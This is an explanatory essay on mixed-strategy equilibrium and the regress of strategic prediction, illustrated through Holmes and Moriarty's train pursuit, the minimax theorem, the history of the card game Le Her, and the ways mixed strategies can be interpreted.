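# Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium and the Infinite Regress of Strategic Prediction

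## Why does predicting a rival lead to an infinite regress?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Chess is the usual example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists elections, wage bargaining, arms races and international negotiations. Anyone who wants to choose well in such a situation has to predict people who are trying to predict them. Where interests conflict, this can lead to an infinite regress, in which he expects that I expect that he expects, and so on, without ever settling on a definite move.

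The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern worked on this regress in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1944 he and the mathematician John von Neumann published an answer, proposing that a theory of such rivalries should predict the probabilities of each rival's possible moves rather than the move itself. Game theorists now call a stable set of these probabilities a mixed-strategy equilibrium. How much of the original difficulty this answer removes is still disputed.

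### The pursuit of Sherlock Holmes

Morgenstern took his example from Arthur Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem*, in which the detective Sherlock Holmes flees from the criminal Professor Moriarty. He first used it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, which he thought inherently impossible because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman's history *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He used it again in a 1935 article, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, where he can take a boat to the Continent. He has seen Moriarty at the station and expects him to hire a faster special train and be waiting at Dover. So Holmes gets out at an intermediate station (Canterbury in Doyle's story), and the special goes past. Morgenstern pointed out that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this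 and stopped at the intermediate station himself. Holmes would then have had to foresee that too, and stay on the train to Dover.

To treat the pursuit as a game, we have to specify the players, their possible choices, and the results. The players are Holmes and Moriarty. Each has a set of pure strategies, which are definite choices of action, here getting out at Dover or at Canterbury. (In a longer game such as chess, a pure strategy is a complete plan for every occasion on which the player might have to move.) Each combination of choices leads to an outcome, and a payoff is a number that records how good that outcome is for one player. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, quotes at length a retelling by von Neumann and Morgenstern that adds two conditions. Each man must choose where to get out without knowing the other's choice, and Moriarty is certain to kill Holmes if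 they end up on the same platform.

| | Moriarty goes to Dover | Moriarty stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes goes to Dover** | Holmes dies | Holmes escapes to the Continent |
| **Holmes stops at Canterbury** | Holmes survives, still in England | Holmes dies |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* gives the two men payoffs that add up to zero in each of the four outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed such numbers to reach their solution, in which each man chooses one station with 60 percent probability and the other with 40 percent. The regress arises even without exact payoffs, as long as Moriarty wants to meet Holmes and Holmes wants to avoid him.

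### The cycle of best responses

A player's best response is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Suppose Holmes intends to go to Dover. We can then trace each player's best response in turn.

1. Moriarty's best response to Holmes at Dover is to go to Dover.
2. Holmes's best response to Moriarty at Dover is to stop at Canterbury.
3. Moriarty's best response to Holmes at Canterbury is to stop at Canterbury.
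4. Holmes's best response to Moriarty at Canterbury is to go to Dover.

The fourth step returns to the intention from which the first one started, so the reasoning repeats. Starting from a different station, or from Moriarty's plans instead of Holmes's, only changes where one enters the cycle.

The same conclusion follows from the table alone, without tracing what each man thinks the other will do. When the men meet, Holmes would have done better at the other station, and when they miss each other, Moriarty would have. So none of the four pairs of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The children's game of matching pennies has the same structure. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have won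 by showing the other side.

As the story shows, even a very intelligent player cannot escape the circle by thinking further ahead. Doyle's Holmes, who has just described Moriarty as his intellectual equal, asks what he would do in Moriarty's place and predicts that Moriarty will engage a special train. He responds to that prediction and reasons no further. After the special passes, he remarks that it would have been a masterstroke for Moriarty to deduce what Holmes would deduce. Holmes wins because he is exactly one step ahead. Had he credited Moriarty with that masterstroke, he would have gone on to Dover and met Moriarty, who had not reasoned that far. Extra steps of reasoning help only when a player takes the right number more than the rival, so the player must also predict how many steps the rival will take.

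Morgenstern also considered a cruder escape, in which one of the men simply makes up his mind. He accepted that the chain could "never be broken by an act of knowledge" and that only an arbitrary decision would end it, but he objected that the other man would have to foresee that decision too. This objection is the weakest step in his argument. It holds if the man chooses Canterbury for a reason, or from a habit, that a clever opponent could reconstruct. But if Holmes tosses a coin once the train has left, Moriarty cannot predict the result, however well he understands Holmes's mind.

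Without such devices the paradox holds. In *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a post on his blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner explains that both men can foresee each other correctly and act in their own best interest exactly when the game has an equilibrium. If they can make only definite choices, the pursuit has none, so mutual correct foresight is impossible however able the two men are. Even the foresight of demigods, which Morgenstern pictured economic theorists as attributing to ordinary people, would not help.

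The 1935 article prompted the mathematician Eduard Čech to direct Morgenstern to von Neumann's 1928 paper on two-person zero-sum games, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

### Why a rival is not like the weather

Uncertainty alone does not produce a regress. Holmes cannot know whether fog will delay the Dover boat, but he can find out how often it does and plan accordingly, and his plan will not affect the fog. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern contrasted a participant in an economy with Robinson Crusoe, economists' model of a person choosing alone. They called the data Crusoe faces, such as his wants, his materials and perhaps unreliable weather, "dead" because none of it reflects another person's intentions. A participant in an economy also has to deal with other people's actions. His expectations about those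 actions shape his own, and their actions in turn reflect what they expect of him.

Crusoe therefore faces an ordinary maximisation problem, perhaps a laborious one. Someone dealing with other people is trying to maximise a result that depends partly on what those people do, while they are trying to maximise something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that this difference is conceptual, not merely technical. They also argued that assigning probabilities to other people's choices does not remove the difficulty, as it does with Crusoe's weather. Suppose Holmes had a file showing that Moriarty went straight to the end of the line in nine of ten earlier pursuits. Holmes could rely on the file if it described fog, but Moriarty knows his own record and can expect Holmes to get out early because of it. The probabilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern went on to use had to come from somewhere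 other than past frequencies.

### Games in which the chain stops

Mutual prediction does not always cycle. In the following zero-sum game, the numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the row player expects column 1. She plays row 1, which gives her 3 instead of the 1 she would get from row 2. The column player, expecting row 1, chooses column 2 and loses 2 instead of 3. If the row player expects column 2, she still does best with row 1, which gives her 2 instead of 0, so the reasoning stops there. An analyst who predicted "row 1 and column 2" could announce the prediction to both players, and neither would want to do anything else.

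That game is easy because each player has a choice that is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Here the best choice does depend on the rival. A row player who expects column 3 will play row 3, hoping for 10. The column player's best response to row 3 is column 1, where he loses only 3. The row player's best response to column 1 is row 2, for 7. Against row 2, the column player does best with either column 2 or column 3, losing 5 instead of 7. If he takes column 2, the chain stops, because row 2 is also the row player's best response to column 2. If he takes column 3, the row player has a reason to move again, so a stable pair can exist even though some paths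 of reasoning don't lead straight to it. Neither player needs to hide his choice, because the row player can announce row 2 in advance and still be sure of at least 5, and the column player can announce column 2 and be sure of losing no more than 5.

Holmes's safety depends on Moriarty not knowing which station he will pick, and Moriarty likewise has to keep his own choice hidden to catch him. The regress arises in games of this kind, where any definite choice becomes a bad one once the rival knows it.

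### The player's question and the analyst's

The encyclopedia's article opens with a different example, the stag hunt. Two hunters have set out after a deer, which they can catch only together, and have lost sight of each other. Each can keep to the plan or go after a hare alone. The article's two questions are what a hunter should do and what she will do.

A player and an analyst ask different questions. Holmes, on the train, wants to know where to get out. He controls one of the two choices that determine whether he escapes, and he needs an action and a reason to prefer it. An analyst predicts what will happen, like a bookmaker taking bets on whether Holmes reaches the Continent. The analyst controls neither choice and may be content to say that an outcome is likely.

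The regress affects choosing more than predicting, though people often confuse the two because a player has to predict in order to choose. A bookmaker who bets privately on "Holmes at Canterbury, Moriarty at Dover" can be right, and in Doyle's story he would have been. His forecast has no effect on the play as long as neither man hears of it. Holmes cannot keep his reasoning separate from the game, since Moriarty is trying to reproduce it. An analyst faces the same problem only when the players can read the forecast or work it out from the analyst's theory.

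### What would count as a way out

The distinction matters because a claim to have solved the regress can mean at least three things.

It can mean that someone has found a prediction that does not contradict itself. A prediction passes this test if neither player would have a reason to act against it when both know and believe it. "Row 1 and column 2" passes in the first of the two zero-sum games above. In the pursuit, all four definite predictions fail. For example, if Moriarty believes the prediction that Holmes will be at Canterbury and Moriarty at Dover, he will get out at Canterbury instead. The test is a matter of logic, so nobody has to publish the prediction.

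A player may want advice that he has reason to follow, not just a consistent prediction. The stag hunt shows the difference. Suppose a hunter values her share of a deer at 2, a hare at 1 and catching nothing at 0. If both hunt the deer, neither gains by switching to a hare, and if both hunt hares, neither gains by hunting the deer alone. Both predictions are therefore consistent, but a hunter who can't see her partner learns from them only that she should do whatever her partner is doing, which she already knew. Holmes could likewise accept that a description of his conduct is consistent and still ask why he should act that way.

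Finally, a way out can mean a forecast that matches what people actually do. Such a forecast can succeed even if it fails the test of consistency, as the bookmaker's would have done. Economists have built models on this possibility, such as level-k models, in which each player assumes that the others reason one step less far than he does, so the chain of responses ends and the analyst can name the move. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) traces the idea to Morgenstern's 1928 telling of the pursuit. John Maynard Keynes's newspaper beauty contest, in which entrants try to guess one another's guesses, usually gets the credit, but it came eight years later. A consistent forecast can also be wrong, because the players are tired, misjudge each other, or want something other than what the analyst supposed.

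A forecast that gives odds is also harder to test than one that names a station. One journey can refute a bookmaker who predicted Canterbury, but not one who said Canterbury was somewhat more likely than the other station. Carter makes a related complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern, who wrote as if Holmes were already partly dead when his train left London. Carter objects that in the actual pursuit Holmes either dies or escapes.

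## How does a mixed strategy end the regress?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern have Holmes and Moriarty each choose a station at random, using probabilities he sets himself. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player chooses among his pure strategies. Holmes might put ten slips of paper in his hat, four marked "Dover" and six marked "Canterbury", and get out at whichever station he draws. As with a coin tossed on the train, Moriarty cannot predict the result, because Holmes's reasoning determines only how many slips to mark for each station, not which one he draws. To calculate the best number of each, we need numerical values for the four outcomes.

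### The worth of foreseeing a rival

The table shows the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern chose for Moriarty, the row player. Since the game is zero-sum, Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Killing Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty wherever it happens. Moriarty gets 0 if Holmes survives but is still in England, since neither man has gained anything, and loses 50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent. These figures are a matter of judgement, and their sizes matter as well as their order. As Carter explains, a player who mixes faces a random payoff, and von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their theory of expected utility to deal with this. In that theory a gamble is worth the average of its payoffs, weighted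 by probability. With these payoffs, Moriarty is therefore indifferent between having Holmes at large in England and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of killing him and a two-thirds chance of losing him to the Continent, because a third of 100 less two thirds of 50 is 0. Anyone who finds this implausible can change the −50, which will also change the solution.

Suppose first that each man must choose a definite station and fears that the other will foresee his choice. Moriarty's worst payoff is 0 if he goes to Dover and −50 if he stops at Canterbury, so the most he can guarantee himself is 0, by going to Dover. Holmes is in a weaker position, since a Moriarty who foresees his choice gains 100 at either station. Moriarty therefore gets 0 if he goes to Dover and Holmes foresees it, and 100 if he foresees Holmes's choice, and the gap between the two is the value of foresight in this game.

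The three-by-three example had no such gap, because both players could secure a result of 5. Game theorists call such an outcome a saddle point, after a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along a ridge and the highest point on the road across it. Williams (1954) estimated in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND Corporation primer, that a four-by-four table of random numbers has a saddle point only about one time in ten. In larger zero-sum games, therefore, the regress usually arises.

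### Finding the odds

Let q be the probability with which Moriarty goes to Dover. His average payoff depends on what Holmes does:

- If Holmes goes to Dover, it is 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50.
- If Holmes stops at Canterbury, it is 0q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 100q.

Raising q, the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover, increases his average payoff if Holmes goes there too and lowers it if Holmes gets out early. If Moriarty fears that Holmes may learn q, he can count only on the smaller of these two payoffs. The smaller payoff is as large as possible when the two are equal, so 150q − 50 = 100 − 100q, which gives q = 0.6. Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does.

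Holmes can make the same calculation. Let p be the probability that he goes to Dover. Moriarty then averages 100p by going to Dover, and −50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 150p by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes wants to make the larger of these amounts as small as possible, and it is again smallest when the two are equal. Solving 100p = 100 − 150p gives p = 0.4, so Moriarty averages 40 either way.

Whatever the other does, Moriarty can therefore secure an average payoff of at least 40, and Holmes can hold him to an average of no more than 40. This closes the gap of 100, and game theorists call 40 the value of the game.

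The two equations are examples of the indifference condition. A player who mixes must expect the same payoff from every action he uses, because otherwise he would drop the worse one. So each man's odds must be the ones that make the other man indifferent. Holmes goes to Dover 40 percent of the time because at that rate Moriarty expects the same payoff at either station.

If Moriarty expects Holmes to use his 40 percent odds, he averages 40 at either station, and so with any mixture of the two. If Holmes expects Moriarty to use his 60 percent odds, he loses 40 on average wherever he gets out. Neither man can therefore gain by changing his odds, even if both know the other's. The chain of "he expects that I expect that he expects" can go on for any number of rounds, and the same two sets of odds remain best responses in each. This pair of strategies is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. Indifference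 is weak support for it, however, because it gives neither man a reason to adopt the odds in the first place.

### "48% dead"

The two men draw separately, so we can multiply their probabilities.

| Moriarty | Holmes | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | Holmes dies | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | Holmes dies | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| Dover | Canterbury | Holmes survives, still in England | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
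| Canterbury | Dover | Holmes escapes to the Continent | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

Holmes has a 48 percent chance of dying, or, as von Neumann and Morgenstern put it in a footnote, he is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria Station. The most likely single outcome is still the one Doyle wrote. They excused Doyle for treating a 60 percent probability as a certainty, but thought it misleading that Holmes wins completely when the odds favor Moriarty.

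Carter, who prints the footnote in full, calls it extraordinary. The 48 percent is a chance that Holmes faces before the pursuit begins, and he should insist on playing the game out. The footnote also mentions Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the whole trip is unnecessary because the loser could be determined before the start. Carter concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not yet absorbed the implications of their own theory. He is right to criticize the phrase, but the calculation the footnote comments on is correct, and a single footnote, possibly a playful one, is weak evidence for his conclusion.

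We should also be careful with the figure because Holmes's mixture guarantees his average payoff, but his risk of death still depends on what Moriarty does. If Holmes goes to Dover with a probability of 40 percent, he dies with a probability of 40 percent when Moriarty goes to Dover and 60 percent when Moriarty stops at Canterbury. His average payoff is −40 in both cases, because when Moriarty stops at Canterbury, Holmes always reaches the Continent if he survives.

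This also explains why a fair coin is a bad choice for Holmes. If Moriarty learned that Holmes was tossing a coin, he would go to Dover every time, meet Holmes on half of all journeys and average 50. The Scientific American article recommends the solution over a plan in which each man tosses a fair coin because the solution raises Holmes's chance of survival from 50 to 52 percent. But by the article's own figures, Holmes averages −37.5 when both men toss coins, which is better than the −40 he averages under the solution.

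### What the rival may know

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) recounts that von Neumann, in his 1928 paper, first asked what a player should choose if the opponent knew the choice, which the rules of the game forbid. A player who sets his odds as if the opponent knew them is no worse off if the opponent does learn them. If Moriarty learns that Holmes's hat holds four slips for Dover and six for Canterbury, he still averages 40 at either station.

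If Moriarty sees the slip that Holmes draws, he gains 100 every time instead of 40 on average. If Holmes sees Moriarty's draw instead, he always gets away, and Moriarty's average falls to 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 50 = −20. Either man would be 60 worse off on average if the other could see his draw.

Williams turns this into a rule for commanders. The enemy may know everything you have done, and even your odds, but you must keep each new decision secret. He thinks the safe way to do this is to let a chance device decide at the last moment, so that your next move is "just as obscure to you as it is to him". If Holmes went to Dover on exactly two journeys in every five according to some pattern, his long-run frequencies would be correct, but Moriarty could find the pattern in the record and predict the next journey. If Holmes draws afresh each time, Moriarty can learn only the 40 percent frequency from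 the record, which does not help him.

Williams points out that in a game with two actions each and no saddle point, good play gives the same average result whatever the other side does, so it gains nothing from the other side's blunders. If Moriarty always goes to Dover out of habit, a Holmes who relies on his hat still loses 40 on average, though he could lose nothing by getting out at Canterbury every time. Kjeldsen notes that critics have called the solution too defensive for this reason, since it is the best a player can do in the worst case. The criticism has force against a weak opponent, but if Moriarty may be feigning the habit, a Holmes who tries to exploit it must again guess what Moriarty expects him to do, and the regress returns.

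### The minimax theorem

The pursuit might have been a lucky case, with a gap that happened to close. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that it always closes in a zero-sum game between two players who each have a finite number of pure strategies. Let x stand for the first player's mixed strategy, y for the second player's, and E(x, y) for the first player's average payoff. Then, according to the minimax theorem,

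max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)].

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can secure if the second learns the odds x and chooses the most harmful response. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first if the first learns the odds y. The two sides are equal, their common value is the value of the game, and each player has a mixed strategy that secures it.

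When each player has two actions, a graph is enough to prove the theorem. The horizontal axis shows the probability, from 0 to 1, that the first player uses his first action, and the vertical axis shows his average payoff. Each action of the second player gives a straight line. In the pursuit, the line for "Holmes at Dover" rises from −50 to 100 as Moriarty goes to Dover more often, and the line for "Holmes at Canterbury" falls from 100 to 0. At each probability, the first player can count only on the lower of the two payoffs, so he should choose the probability that makes this lower payoff as high as possible. This guarantees him an average payoff of v, the highest value the lower payoff reaches. It remains to show that the second player can stop him from getting more.

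If the highest point of the roof is at the left or right edge of the drawing, the line that forms the roof next to that edge is highest there, at v. The second player can choose that line's action and never concede more than v. The game then has a saddle point, and neither player needs to mix.

Otherwise the highest point lies between the edges, where a climbing line crosses a falling one. (If one of the two lines is level there, the second player uses the action it belongs to.) When the second player mixes his two actions, he averages the two lines, and the right weights make the average level. Since both lines pass through the highest point, so does their average. The second player therefore concedes exactly v, whatever the first player does, which completes the proof. In the pursuit the lines have slopes of 150 and −100. Holmes's odds of 0.4 and 0.6 are the weights that cancel these slopes,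 since 0.4 × 150 = 0.6 × 100.

Cut the Knot's *The Minimax Theorem* has an interactive version of the drawing that lets readers change the four payoffs and see a game with a saddle point become one where the optimal strategies are mixed.

With more actions, the problem can no longer be drawn on paper, but it keeps its form. The second player looks for probabilities that add up to one, and for the smallest v such that none of the first player's actions earns more than v on average. This is a linear programme, which means maximising or minimising a linear quantity within linear limits. The first player's problem is its mirror image, called the dual, and by the duality theorem of linear programming the two have the same optimal value. Conversely, George Dantzig showed in 1951 that linear programmes can be turned into zero-sum games, except in one case, which Adler (2012) resolved.

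Whitty, in *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, uses linear programming to solve a game whose value is hard to guess. Alice and Bob each choose red or blue, and each colour has a price. If they match, Alice wins the sum of the two prices. If they differ, she pays Bob twice the price of her own colour. If red costs 1 and blue costs 3, Alice wins 4 for a match and pays 2 or 6 for a mismatch. By choosing red with probability 5/8, she gains an average of a quarter per round whichever colour Bob picks, even though the game looks fair because 2 and 6 average 4. The game is fair only if the prices are equal.

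John Nash later proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. The protection against a rival who learns the odds does not extend to all these games. In a zero-sum game, a rival who is indifferent between two actions can't hurt you by switching between them, because if his payoff doesn't change, neither does yours. In other games, he may be able to lower your payoff without lowering his own.

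### Odds that move the wrong way

Suppose now that the Continent matters more, so that Holmes's escape by way of Dover gives Moriarty a payoff of −100 instead of −50, and Holmes 100 instead of 50. Holmes's equation becomes 100p = 100 − 200p, which gives p = 1/3, so he goes to Dover less often than before, even though he gains more by escaping that way. Moriarty's equation becomes 200q − 100 = 100 − 100q, so he goes to Dover with a probability of 2/3. The probability of capture falls from 48 percent to 4/9, or about 44 percent, and the probability that Holmes reaches the Continent falls from 16 percent to 1/9, or about 11 percent.

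To see why, suppose Holmes still went to Dover 40 percent of the time. Moriarty would still average 40 at Dover, but he would average only 60 − 40 = 20 at Canterbury, because Holmes's escapes would hurt him twice as much. Moriarty would therefore always go to Dover. Holmes, expecting this, would do better at Canterbury, so he would have to lower his probability of going to Dover until Moriarty again found it worthwhile to stop at Canterbury. This happens when the probability reaches one third.

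The higher stake helps Holmes indirectly. His average loss falls from 40 to 33⅓, mostly because Moriarty is more worried about the escape and goes to Canterbury less often. In general, if Moriarty loses c from the escape, Holmes goes to Dover with probability 100/(200 + c) and Moriarty with probability (100 + c)/(200 + c).

| Cost to Moriarty of the escape | Holmes goes to Dover | Moriarty goes to Dover | Holmes dies | Holmes reaches the Continent | Value to Moriarty |
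|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50 |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 16% | 40 |
| 100 | 33% | 67% | 44% | 11% | 33 |
| 200 | 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 6% | 25 |

This changes both men's payoffs, because the game is zero-sum. Suppose instead that only Holmes came to value the Continent at 100, while Moriarty still lost 50 if Holmes escaped there. The game would no longer be zero-sum, but we could solve it with the same indifference conditions. Moriarty would go to Dover with a probability of 2/3, and Holmes would still go there with a probability of 40 percent. In an equilibrium of this kind, changing a player's own payoffs changes his opponent's probabilities but not his own. This is a strange property for a theory of choice, and experiments would have to test whether real players behave this way.

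Brown University's *Handout 4 for Zero Sum Games* tells the pursuit differently but arrives at the same odds. If he avoids Moriarty, Holmes is certain to reach Europe from Dover but has only a one-in-two chance by boat from Canterbury. The payoffs are his chances of survival, so they are 1 if he gets away from Dover, one half if he gets away from Canterbury, and 0 if the men meet. This is the version with a cost of 100 on another scale. As Williams explains, adding a constant to all the payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive one, does not affect how people should play. Holmes therefore goes to Dover one time in three and to Canterbury two times in three, which gives him a one-in-three chance of survival whatever Moriarty does.

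Williams gives an equally surprising military example. Blue has two installations, one three times as valuable as the other, and can defend only one. Red can attack only one. Many people would send Red to the more valuable target, but Red should attack the lesser one three times in four, and Blue should defend the valuable one three times in four. If the lesser installation is worth one unit, an attack on the valuable one succeeds a quarter of the time and destroys three units, while an attack on the lesser one succeeds three quarters of the time and destroys one. Either attack therefore destroys three quarters of a unit on average. Intuition is a better guide in another of his examples, in which a fighter attacks one of two bombers without knowing which carries the bomb. The obvious place for the bomb is the better-protected position, and the fighter should attack that position two times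 in three.

### From a card game to a theorem

Mathematicians studying games of chance encountered the regress, and found a mixed strategy that resolved it, two centuries before von Neumann. In 1713 the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort published letters in the second edition of his book on games of chance. In some of them he, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and two friends argue about a card game called Le Her. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, follow the argument through these letters and later unpublished ones.

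Pierre deals one card to Paul and one to himself. Paul may make Pierre exchange cards with him, unless Pierre has a king. Pierre may then exchange his card for one from the pack, but he has to keep his own if he draws a king. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties. Everyone agreed that a player should keep high cards and exchange low ones, but they disagreed about what Paul should do with a seven and Pierre with an eight. These are Paul's chances of winning, out of 5,525.

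| | Pierre exchanges an eight | Pierre keeps an eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Paul exchanges a seven** | 2,828 | 2,838 |
| **Paul keeps a seven** | 2,834 | 2,828 |

If Paul exchanges, Pierre should exchange. But then Paul should keep, so Pierre should keep, and then Paul should exchange. One of Montmort's friends, the Abbé d'Orbais, called this a circle and thought it made a solution impossible. Bernoulli maintained that Paul should always exchange. He considered having an undecided Paul draw a white or a black token from a bag, but insisted on equal numbers of each, because unequal numbers would mean that Paul was not undecided. He then calculated that Paul would do worse this way than by always exchanging.

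The other friend, an Englishman named Waldegrave, saw that the numbers of tokens need not be equal. If Paul has three tokens for exchanging and five for keeping, his chance of winning is 2,831¾ in 5,525 whatever Pierre does. If Pierre has five for exchanging and three for keeping, Paul cannot do better than that. This is the minimax solution, found without any general theory. It improves on Paul's best definite rule by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the correspondents went on arguing about it for years.

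Montmort and Bernoulli were arguing, as Bellhouse and Fillion show, about what it means to solve a game. Montmort accepted the calculation but not that it settled what Paul should do. In 1715 he wrote that he would recommend the odds of three to five in print, but would quietly give Paul different advice if he were facing an ordinary player and not a mathematician. He thought no calculation could supply that advice, since it depends on how badly the opponent plays. Bernoulli, who by then accepted the odds of three to five, replied that they were still the best solution despite such finesse. Both men had a point. Montmort wanted to predict how the opponent would play, and Waldegrave's odds are for a player who has no prediction he can trust.

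The French mathematician Émile Borel took up the problem in 1921, apparently without help from the old letters. According to Kjeldsen, Borel considered symmetric games, in which neither player has an advantage, and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that guaranteed an even chance. He found that this was possible with three pure strategies but doubted that it was with more. In 1923 he showed that it was also possible with five, and probably with seven, but he still expected it to fail for larger numbers. By 1926 he had left the question open. That December, von Neumann presented his general proof in Göttingen, and he published it in 1928. He said that he had worked independently and had heard of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs of his paper.

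The 1928 proof of the minimax theorem was notoriously hard. The 1944 book has a much simpler one, partly because Morgenstern happened on an algebraic proof by Jean Ville in a library and showed it to von Neumann. In 1953 another French mathematician, Maurice Fréchet, proposed that Borel should be recognized as the initiator of game theory. Von Neumann replied that Borel had been the first to introduce mixed strategies, but that there could be no theory of games on that basis without the minimax theorem.

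Von Neumann was defending his own priority, but he was right about the regress. If Borel's doubts had been correct, there would be symmetric games in which a rival who learned a player's odds could profit from them, no matter which odds the player chose. The player would then have to hide his odds as well as his draw, the rival would have to guess them, and the regress would start again with mixtures in place of stations.

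## What does the probability in a mixed strategy describe?

Holmes's 40 percent probability of going to Dover comes from an equation about Moriarty's payoffs. An analyst who wants to use it as a forecast needs to know what it describes. It may be the chance that Holmes draws a slip marked "Dover" from a hat, the share of fugitives in his position who go to Dover, or how often Holmes has a private reason to prefer going there. Or it may be how strongly Moriarty expects Holmes to be there. Game theorists have defended each of these four interpretations, which lead to the same numbers but justify different forecasts.

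### Equilibrium when interests are not opposed

Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, argues that the minimax theorem is restricted to two-player zero-sum games because von Neumann stated it as an equality between the payoffs that each player can guarantee himself. Nash's condition, that no player gains by changing only his own strategy, makes sense for any number of players with any mixture of common and opposed interests.

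Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, gives the formal definition. Take a list of strategies s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each player, and let uᵢ be player i's average payoff. The list is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy tᵢ that i could use instead,

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s with tᵢ in place of sᵢ).

The strategies may be pure or mixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategies that satisfy the condition are the minimax solutions. In other games they can be rather different, as in an example from *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2005). Two friends want to spend the evening together but can't reach each other. One prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky. The Bach lover's payoff is listed first.

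| | Stravinsky lover goes to Bach | Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach lover goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This game has three equilibria: both friends go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or each goes to his or her own favourite with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium they meet with probability only 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. In either of the other two equilibria, even the friend who gives way gets a higher payoff.

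Neither friend needs to hide a choice here, since either would gladly announce where he or she was going. The equilibrium odds also don't protect either friend against the other's choice. If the Bach lover uses hers and her friend always goes to Stravinsky, she averages 1/3. She could guarantee an average of 2/3, the same as in equilibrium, by going to Bach only one time in three. In the pursuit, the equilibrium odds are also the safe odds, so Holmes has a reason to use them. The Bach lover's equilibrium odds only make her friend indifferent, which she has no particular wish to do.

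### A deliberate lottery

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities literally, as the odds a player chooses and then uses to pick a move at random. If Holmes and Moriarty both do this, an analyst can treat the pursuit as a random process. Holmes has a 48 percent chance of dying on a given journey, and in a thousand such journeys he would die about 480 times, give or take thirty. Before the draw, not even Holmes can make a better forecast.

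Ariel Rubinstein doubts that mixed-strategy equilibrium describes people who randomize. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he argued that theorists define a strategy as a plan of action but then use the word in ways that don't fit the definition, and mixed strategies were one of his three cases. The lecture notes set out his objection to treating a mixed strategy as a lottery. He accepts that poker players bluff, governments audit taxpayers and some shops offer discounts at random. But he thinks people usually randomize to influence what others do, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between his own possible mixtures. A tax authority, for example, cares how often it audits and wants taxpayers to know the rate. A child playing matching pennies doesn't fit the lottery interpretation either, because the child is guessing the other player's choice or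 trying to mislead them.

Another game in the notes, between an officer and a night guard, illustrates the point about audits. The officer's payoff is 3 if he stays in bed and the guard is awake, 2 if he inspects and the guard is awake, 1 if he inspects and the guard is asleep, and 0 if he stays in bed and the guard sleeps. In equilibrium the guard sleeps half the time, and the officer averages 1.5 whether he inspects or not. If the officer instead announces a rate of inspection just high enough to keep the guard awake, and sticks to it, he averages more than 2. He therefore benefits from randomizing and from being known to do so, a reason to randomize that the equilibrium does not include.

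This is a good objection to reading the officer's equilibrium odds as a policy, but an officer who can publish his odds and commit to them is moving first, which is a different game. The objection is weaker in the pursuit, where Holmes gains nothing by announcing his odds.

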